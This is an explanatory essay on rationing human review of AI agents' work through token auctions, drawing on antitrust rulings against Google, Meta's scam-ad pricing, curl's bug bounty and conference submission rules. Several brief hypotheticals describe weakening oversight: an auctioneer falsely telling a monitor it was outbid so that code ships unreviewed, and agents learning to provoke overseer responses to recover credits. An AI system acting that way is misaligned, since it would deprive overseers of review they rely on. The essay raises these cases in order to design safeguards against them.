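In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, partly "to prevent Google from increasing prices by secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions" (NTD, *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*). A five-member technical committee will monitor compliance with the ruling, according to Digiday. Mehta did not require Google to give advertisers more data on individual searches, so they may still struggle to check how a disclosed change affected their prices.

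Google gave notice of appeal in January 2026 and filed its opening brief in May, according to PPC Land (2026). The company argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. The government and a group of states are appealing the remedies, which Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) describes as modest. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21.

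### An auctioneer that also takes part

A separate case concerned display ads on other companies' websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for the software that publishers use to sell ad space and for the exchanges where advertisers bid for it. Google owned the leading product in both markets and used one to favor the other. Under a practice called Last Look, for example, its exchange could see the best rival offer and then beat it.

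The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its exchange and publish the code that picks the final winner. It argued that rules of conduct would require Google "to act contrary to its economic incentives and past behavior" and would leave the court supervising the market. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema rejected both requests, according to PPC Land (2026). She instead adopted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed, according to a second PPC Land report (2026).

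A company that sells AI agents and also runs the auction for its customers' review time would be in a similar position. It could see rival agents' bids and scores before its own agents bid. Hiding the bids from everyone until the auction closes would remove that advantage only if the company's own agents could not get around the rule.

### Higher prices for suspected scammers

In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation based on internal documents from Meta, Facebook's owner. According to the Gulf Times reprint, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated in the documents that users saw 15 billion scam ads a day.

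Meta banned an advertiser only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected scammers more to advertise, with the stated purpose of discouraging them. PPC Land calls this a "penalty bid" program. An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the penalty matters to the company that collects it. A suspected scammer bids $10 for a place, and two honest advertisers bid $5 and $4. The platform multiplies the scammer's bid by a penalty factor and uses ordinary second-price rules with scores.

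| Penalty factor | Winner | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | Suspected scammer | $5.00 |
| 0.6 | Suspected scammer | $8.33 |
| 0.4 | Honest advertiser | $4.00 |

A penalty large enough to keep the scammer out costs the platform money. A smaller penalty earns the platform more than no penalty would, but users still see the ad. Meta doesn't appear to have published its pricing formula, so we can't infer from this what it earned from the program.

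The Meta team that vetted suspect ads also had a guideline not to reduce revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025, according to Manual do Usuário's *Facebook and Instagram are paradises for scammers, reveal Meta's internal documents*. In 2023, users filed more than 100,000 valid reports a week, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. A later Reuters investigation found that nearly a fifth of Meta's $18 billion in 2024 ad revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, as Fortune (2025) reports.

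Meta disputes this picture. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the documents "present a selective view" and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, according to *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. The company also called the revenue estimate "overly inclusive", according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta made billions from scam ads, reports say; company disputes figures*. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users had stopped reporting them.

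Tokens remove part of the temptation, because an auctioneer that returns them all to the bidders can't keep the penalties. But a company could still cap its safeguards as Meta did, for example by letting review delay no more than a fixed share of releases. And when the auctioneer thinks an action is probably dangerous, say with 90% confidence, it should send the action for compulsory review instead of charging the agent more for a place in the queue.

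### Auctions that a seller has no reason to rig

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study when an auctioneer would follow its own rules without supervision. In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder could notice. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer gains nothing by breaking them in this way.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. In the earlier one-slot example, the checkout agent bid 9 tokens and paid the second-highest bid, 6. The auctioneer could claim that the second bid was 8.90 and charge that amount. The checkout agent sees only its own bid and the price, so it couldn't tell. If winners pay their own bids, the auctioneer can't inflate the price this way, but bidders no longer have a reason to bid their true values.

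In an auction with a rising price, the auctioneer could pretend that a rival was still bidding, but the real bidder might then drop out. Suppose all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the reserve is 50, and the last rival leaves at 60. The auctioneer can sell at 60 for certain. If it pushes the price to 70, the remaining bidder stays with a probability of 75%, so the average revenue is 52.5. If the reserve were zero and the last real rival left at 20, the auctioneer would gain by pretending, because raising the price to 50 would earn 31.25 on average instead of 20.

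Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction that raises the most revenue possible and charges only winners has all three properties in this table. Their proof assumes that bidders' values are independent and come from the same range.

| Auction, with the best reserve | One round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
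| Rising price | No | Yes | Yes |

Some internet ad auctions have to finish in milliseconds, so they can't use several rounds, according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *An auction trilemma?* (2019). A review slot lasts minutes, and software can respond to a rising price in seconds. In the experiments by Zhu, Shah and Parkes described earlier, language models also bid closer to their true values when the price rose in steps. A rising price therefore seems a good way to sell single slots, though it would be harder to use for sets of items with different lengths.

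However, Akbarpour and Li assume the auctioneer wants revenue. Someone who runs an auction with tokens may care more about which item wins, and then none of the three formats is safe. If a manager wants the checkout code to go live without delay, the auctioneer can falsely tell the monitor that it was outbid. The monitor can't check this, whatever the winner pays. The auctioneer could also lower the monitor's quality score.

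Publishing every bid and score after each round would let bidders recalculate the result, but not judge whether the scores were fair. It would also show rivals how high they could bid to drain the monitor's tokens, and help colluding bidders keep prices low. Giving the records only to an independent auditor, much as the search ruling relies on a technical committee, would avoid most of these problems.

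### Who would run an auction for review time?

The company that employs the overseer is the natural choice. It bears much of the loss when a fault gets through, but its managers may have deadlines to meet, so they gain if warnings about a late project get low scores. They may also have changed jobs by the time the fault appears.

An outside company that sells AI agents may know better how to score their work. But it has a reason to score its own agents generously, and to make review look quick and cheap so that customers will run more agents. If it charged real money for each review slot, it would also gain by filling every slot. In Turan's model, with a capacity of 25 reviews, the overseer catches only 30% of problems by the 60th item. The company would earn as much from that slot as from the first, unless bidders knew how tired the overseer was.

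Overseers could run the auction themselves. They know when they are tired, but they might set a high reserve price to get an easier day, or fill the queue to show that their jobs are necessary.

A company can reduce these temptations by separating the roles. The people who set the scores and the reserve should not answer to anyone whose projects are bidding, and their pay should not depend on tokens collected or slots filled. A better measure of their work is how many serious faults random audits find among the items nobody read. The company should track that figure over months, because Google's experiments suggest the damage from overfilling a queue takes weeks to show.

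## What happened where human gatekeepers charged for or rationed review?

Email users, software maintainers and conference committees already receive more than they can read, and AI now writes much of it. Some of these gatekeepers have charged for review, limited it or stopped offering rewards for submissions. Most changed several things at once while AI tools were improving quickly, so a change in their results may have more than one cause.

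### Postage on email

Kraut, Sunder and colleagues (2005), in *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, ran two laboratory experiments in which people who had to pay postage on email sent fewer messages and were more selective. Loder and colleagues, summarising a 2003 paper by Kraut's group, report that charges based on use reduced communication more than a flat access fee. This makes sense because once a sender has paid a flat fee, the next message is free. An owner who bought a month's access to an overseer would likewise have no financial reason to hold back a trivial question.

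Recipients did not treat postage as a sign of a message's importance. The researchers had thought it might also help recipients judge a message before opening it, since people pay more to send what matters to them. The recipients may have been right, because postage reflects what a message is worth to its sender, and an advertiser may well pay more than a friend.

An auction for review time avoids part of this problem because the bids set the reading order, so the overseer never has to interpret them. But an overseer who may read items in any order could ignore the ranking, just as the recipients ignored the postage.

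Yale Daily News reports that Intel paid for the experiments. The experiments show that a price makes ordinary senders hesitate, but a professional spammer may respond differently.

### How curl ended its bounty

The best-documented recent case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which pays people who find and privately report security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *The pressure* and earlier blog posts how the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, and how AI-written reports then overwhelmed it.

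According to LWN, curl first tried milder measures. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, to the code-sharing site GitHub, but moved back a month later.

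| Period | Rule | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Cash reward | – | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Cash reward | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No reward, reports through GitHub | Fell substantially | – |
| March and April 2026 | No reward, back on HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that junk was no longer a problem by April. But the maintainers had more to read. In 2025, at least 95 of every 100 reports were not vulnerabilities. At April's rate, about 200 reports would have arrived in the time it took to receive 100 in 2025. About 31 of those would have been vulnerabilities and 169 would not, though many of the 169 would have described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

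It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ending the reward. Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the flood, but other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports in the year before curl stopped paying. AI tools were also getting better. People from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same rise in volume and quality, so curl's new rule can't fully explain the improvement.

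On the other hand, several programmes that kept paying for reports still received poor ones. Decred, a cryptocurrency project, complained in May that quality was falling. Elastic, a software company whose bounty used to attract 600 to 850 reports a year, saw the number rise sharply in the first half of 2026 while the share worth reading fell. If better tools alone had raised the quality of curl's reports, these programmes should have benefited too. The comparison is rough because the programmes cover different software and attract different people, but it suggests that removing the reward helped curl.

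People also kept reporting real flaws after the reward ended. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. One of them, reported in September, was among the worst in years. But its finder worked at Anthropic, and salaried researchers can do without a bounty more easily than independent ones.

### When most of the reports are good

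Once curl had filtered out the junk, it had to choose among reports that mostly deserved attention. In May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them.

The curl project responded by rationing review. Throughout July 2026, it accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. From October 26, it asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help assess them, and continued to handle serious ones privately. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over the last few years, maintainers could quickly rate over 90% of submissions below high severity. However, attackers can also read the public reports before a fix reaches users.

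This in effect ranks reports by severity, based on the maintainers' quick first look rather than reporters' claims. LWN quotes the complaint that "every report is labeled critical", and Stenberg says that researchers almost never understate a flaw. An auction would try to make reporters pay for such claims, but where a first look takes only a few minutes, checking them may take less effort.

By contrast, Anthropic's automatic code scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November and rated 44 of them low and one medium, so it wasn't inflating their severity. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and rejected four. Confirmed vulnerabilities made up 11% of the batch, below the year's average, but 91% of the reports identified something to fix, so the batch's usefulness depends on which measure is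 used.

The overloaded maintainers had also been gradually raising their standard for what counted as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 45 might have passed a few months earlier. If this happened in an auction, a bidder's payments and quality score would depend partly on how busy the overseer was when the item arrived. The auctioneer could correct for this by occasionally having reviewers judge old items again.

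### Deposits and fees for reporting bugs

Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports but decided against it. He argued that international payments and refunds would add work, and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. Other projects have tried charging.

In an early count, Decred reported that its bounty had processed 233 submissions and paid for 21. In April 2026, Decred's *Program Delays* (2026) said that reports had increased tenfold in a year and that reviewers were seven to ten days behind. The developers kept the bounty open because the valid reports were still worth the trouble. Five weeks later, they suspended it until they could find protection against spam (Decred, 2026).

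Decred's bounty program reopened on July 14 with a $5 deposit (Decred, *Bounty Program Resumes*, 2026). Decred refunds the deposit if a report is valid, and may also refund it if the report is wrong but made in good faith.

A deposit this small can hardly work by making people weigh their chances. By the formula for deposits given earlier, someone hoping for the top reward of $30,000 should submit whenever the chance of success exceeds

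5 ÷ (30,000 + 5), or about 1 in 6,000.

Even for a reward of $500, the threshold is only 1%. The deposit may still stop people who send reports in bulk, because 1,000 worthless ones would cost $5,000. It may also stop people who won't bother to pay in Decred's own currency. Decred doesn't appear to have published figures on reports since the change, so its effect is unknown.

A month after the bounty reopened, somebody exploited a flaw that a researcher had reported but Decred had not yet fixed. According to Decred (2026), the first attack, on a test network, came just under 72 hours after the report, and attacks on the main network began about 36 hours later. Nothing suggests that the deposit played a part. But with a backlog like April's, of at least a week, reviewers might not have opened the report before the attacks began.

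Cantina, a bug bounty platform, lets each programme decide whether to require a deposit, citing $100 as an example. Researchers get it back if their finding is valid or if it fails for an ordinary reason, such as being out of scope. They lose it for low-effort or AI-generated work. Under an earlier version of the rules, they also lost it for exaggerating a flaw's severity.

Under this rule, honest researchers don't pay for being wrong, which avoids the main problem with deposits that depend on success. But reviewers have to judge effort as well as correctness. AI use is a poor guide to effort, since Stenberg found that almost every report to curl now involves AI, including the good ones.

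The Ethereum blockchain's bug bounty requires researchers to destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency to unlock the submission form, with no refunds, even for valid reports. Nobody receives the money, so no reviewer can gain by rejecting a report. Refundable deposits lack this protection. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen acknowledges that scammers could set up fake bounties to collect deposits. One of his readers suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity.

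### Identity, reputation and more reviewers

A platform can consider who is submitting instead of charging a fee. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) added a tier to its own bounty that pays more to researchers with a good record, with $20,000 for a high-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. To qualify, a researcher needs one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings.

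These criteria count accepted reports but not rejected ones, so someone who sends hundreds of reports to get seven low-severity ones accepted could apparently still qualify. GitHub therefore has to discourage bulk submissions in some other way. Newcomers can still submit, but at the lower public rates.

HackerOne made identity checks compulsory for bounty submissions between July and September 2026, and gave its customers more control over who could submit. Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that submission volume in those three months was still 130% higher than a year earlier and 22% higher than in the previous quarter.

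The queue kept moving mostly because HackerOne added capacity. It hired more reviewers and let AI agents close clear-cut reports, such as spam and duplicates. The agents now process nearly half of all reports. In October, the platform handled about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier and validated 92% of new critical ones within 24 hours. Lee also says the share of useful reports is improving, but gives no figure. HackerOne sells this service, so independent numbers would be more convincing.

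If an agent closes a researcher's report, the researcher can get a person to look at it by leaving a comment. An auctioneer could let bidders appeal a low quality score in a similar way, but if appeals are free, every bidder has a reason to appeal.

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty because automated submissions were growing and the vast majority were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). It directed researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to the code. A reviewer can test a proposed fix, and writing one takes more work than claiming a flaw exists.

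### Paying for a client's or a stranger's attention

Two large commercial networks already use tokens to ration access to people. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, freelancers spend tokens to apply for jobs and can bid extra ones to appear at the top of the client's list. This is close to the proposed auction, but Upwork sells the tokens for real money. A freelancer who badly needs work may be unable to afford a high bid, and Upwork earns more when more people compete for each job. As with search ads, the ranking helps clients only if stronger candidates tend to bid more.

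LinkedIn gives paying members a limited number of credits for messaging people they aren't connected to, and returns the credit when the recipient replies. By reusing returned credits, a recruiter who starts with 50 can send about 62 messages if 20% of recipients reply, and about 100 if half do. This rewards recruiters who choose recipients well, without requiring recipients to fill in a form rating the message.

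But a refusal also counts as a reply, so a sender can recover credits with messages that are hard to ignore, whether or not recipients want them. If agents got a refund for review time whenever the overseer responded, they would learn to provoke responses. There is little public evidence of how either network's rule has changed the number or quality of messages.

### Fees and caps in science

Many journals in economics and finance charge authors to submit a paper, often a few hundred dollars, whether or not they accept it. For an author who values publication at $10,000, submitting is worth a $200 fee only if the chance of acceptance is above 2%. Authors with grants would hold back only their most hopeless papers at that price, but an author who has to pay from a small salary may hold back a good paper too.

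STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, instead capped submissions at five papers per author for its 2027 edition. It also publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names and requires an author of each paper to explain it in a video. The committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

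The two previous editions each received about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The cap didn't keep the total down, although the total might have risen further without it. A limit of five affects only people who would have sent six or more, so it doesn't restrain growth in the number of authors who each send one or two. An auctioneer who limits each owner to five items a day would have the same problem if the number of owners doubled.

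The video is a kind of deposit that authors make in effort rather than money. It should be easy for people who understand their own work and harder for those who don't, unless AI also writes the script. It won't be clear whether the video has improved the papers until reviewers have judged them.

### Asking authors to rank their own papers

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, has tested a method that charges nothing. Authors with several papers rank them from best to worst, and software uses the ranking to correct the reviewers' scores. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the reviewers' scores in the author's order, the software finds the adjusted scores r₁, r₂ and so on that make

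(r₁ − y₁)² + (r₂ − y₂)² + …

as small as possible while keeping r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … .

Suppose reviewers give paper A a 5 and paper B a 7. If the author ranked B first, the scores stay as they are. If the author ranked A first, the software averages them, and both papers get 6.

Authors rank their papers before they see any scores. The true order is the one most likely to agree with the reviewers, so honest authors have their scores averaged the least. Weijie Su, who devised the method, proved that authors do best by ranking honestly when each extra point is worth more to them than the last, as it might be if only outstanding papers win prizes.

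The proof does not cover a simple pass mark. If the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, an author who expects scores of 5 and 7 does better by ranking the weaker paper first. The averaging then gives both papers a 6, so both are accepted, whereas an honest ranking gets only one accepted.

At ICML in 2023, 1,342 authors ranked their own papers, 2,592 submissions in all. *Analysis of the ICML 2023 Ranking Data* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that review scores adjusted using these rankings estimated the average score a paper could expect better than the raw scores did. A follow-up, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), found that the papers authors had ranked highest received about twice as many citations as those they had ranked lowest. Authors may promote their favourites more, which would account for some of the difference. The rankings had no effect on which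 papers the conference accepted, so authors had little reason to lie.

An overseer could ask each owner to rank its waiting items in the same way. That would help the overseer choose among one owner's ten code changes, but not between items from two different owners, and a monitor with a single warning would have nothing to rank.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Number of submissions | Quality | Whom it may keep out |
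|---|---|---|---|
| Postage on each message | Fell in laboratory experiments | Senders were more selective | Senders with little money |
| No reward (curl) | Fell for a month, then doubled | Rose, partly because tools improved | Researchers who live on bounties |
| Refundable deposit (Decred, Cantina) | Unknown | Unknown | People who can't easily pay or don't trust the reviewer |
| Identity checks (HackerOne) | Kept rising | Improving, according to HackerOne | People who need to stay anonymous |
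| Cap on each author (STOC) | Doubled | Not yet known | The most prolific authors |
| Self-ranking (ICML) | Not designed to change it | Scores became more accurate | Nobody |

Postage was the only measure that clearly reduced volume, and it was shown to do so only in a laboratory. Self-ranking has the best evidence of improving judgements, but it doesn't reduce the amount a reviewer has to read.

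The last column is mostly inference, because gatekeepers don't see the reports that people decide not to send. A bounty programme could measure how many reports a deposit deters by waiving it for a random half of its registered researchers. Suppose the half that pays nothing sends 100 reports, 8 of them valid, and the half that pays a deposit sends 40, 6 of them valid. The deposit has spared reviewers 60 reports, but two real flaws have gone unreported. Whether the deposit is worthwhile depends on how serious those two flaws are and how many others the reviewers would have missed while reading the extra 60 reports.
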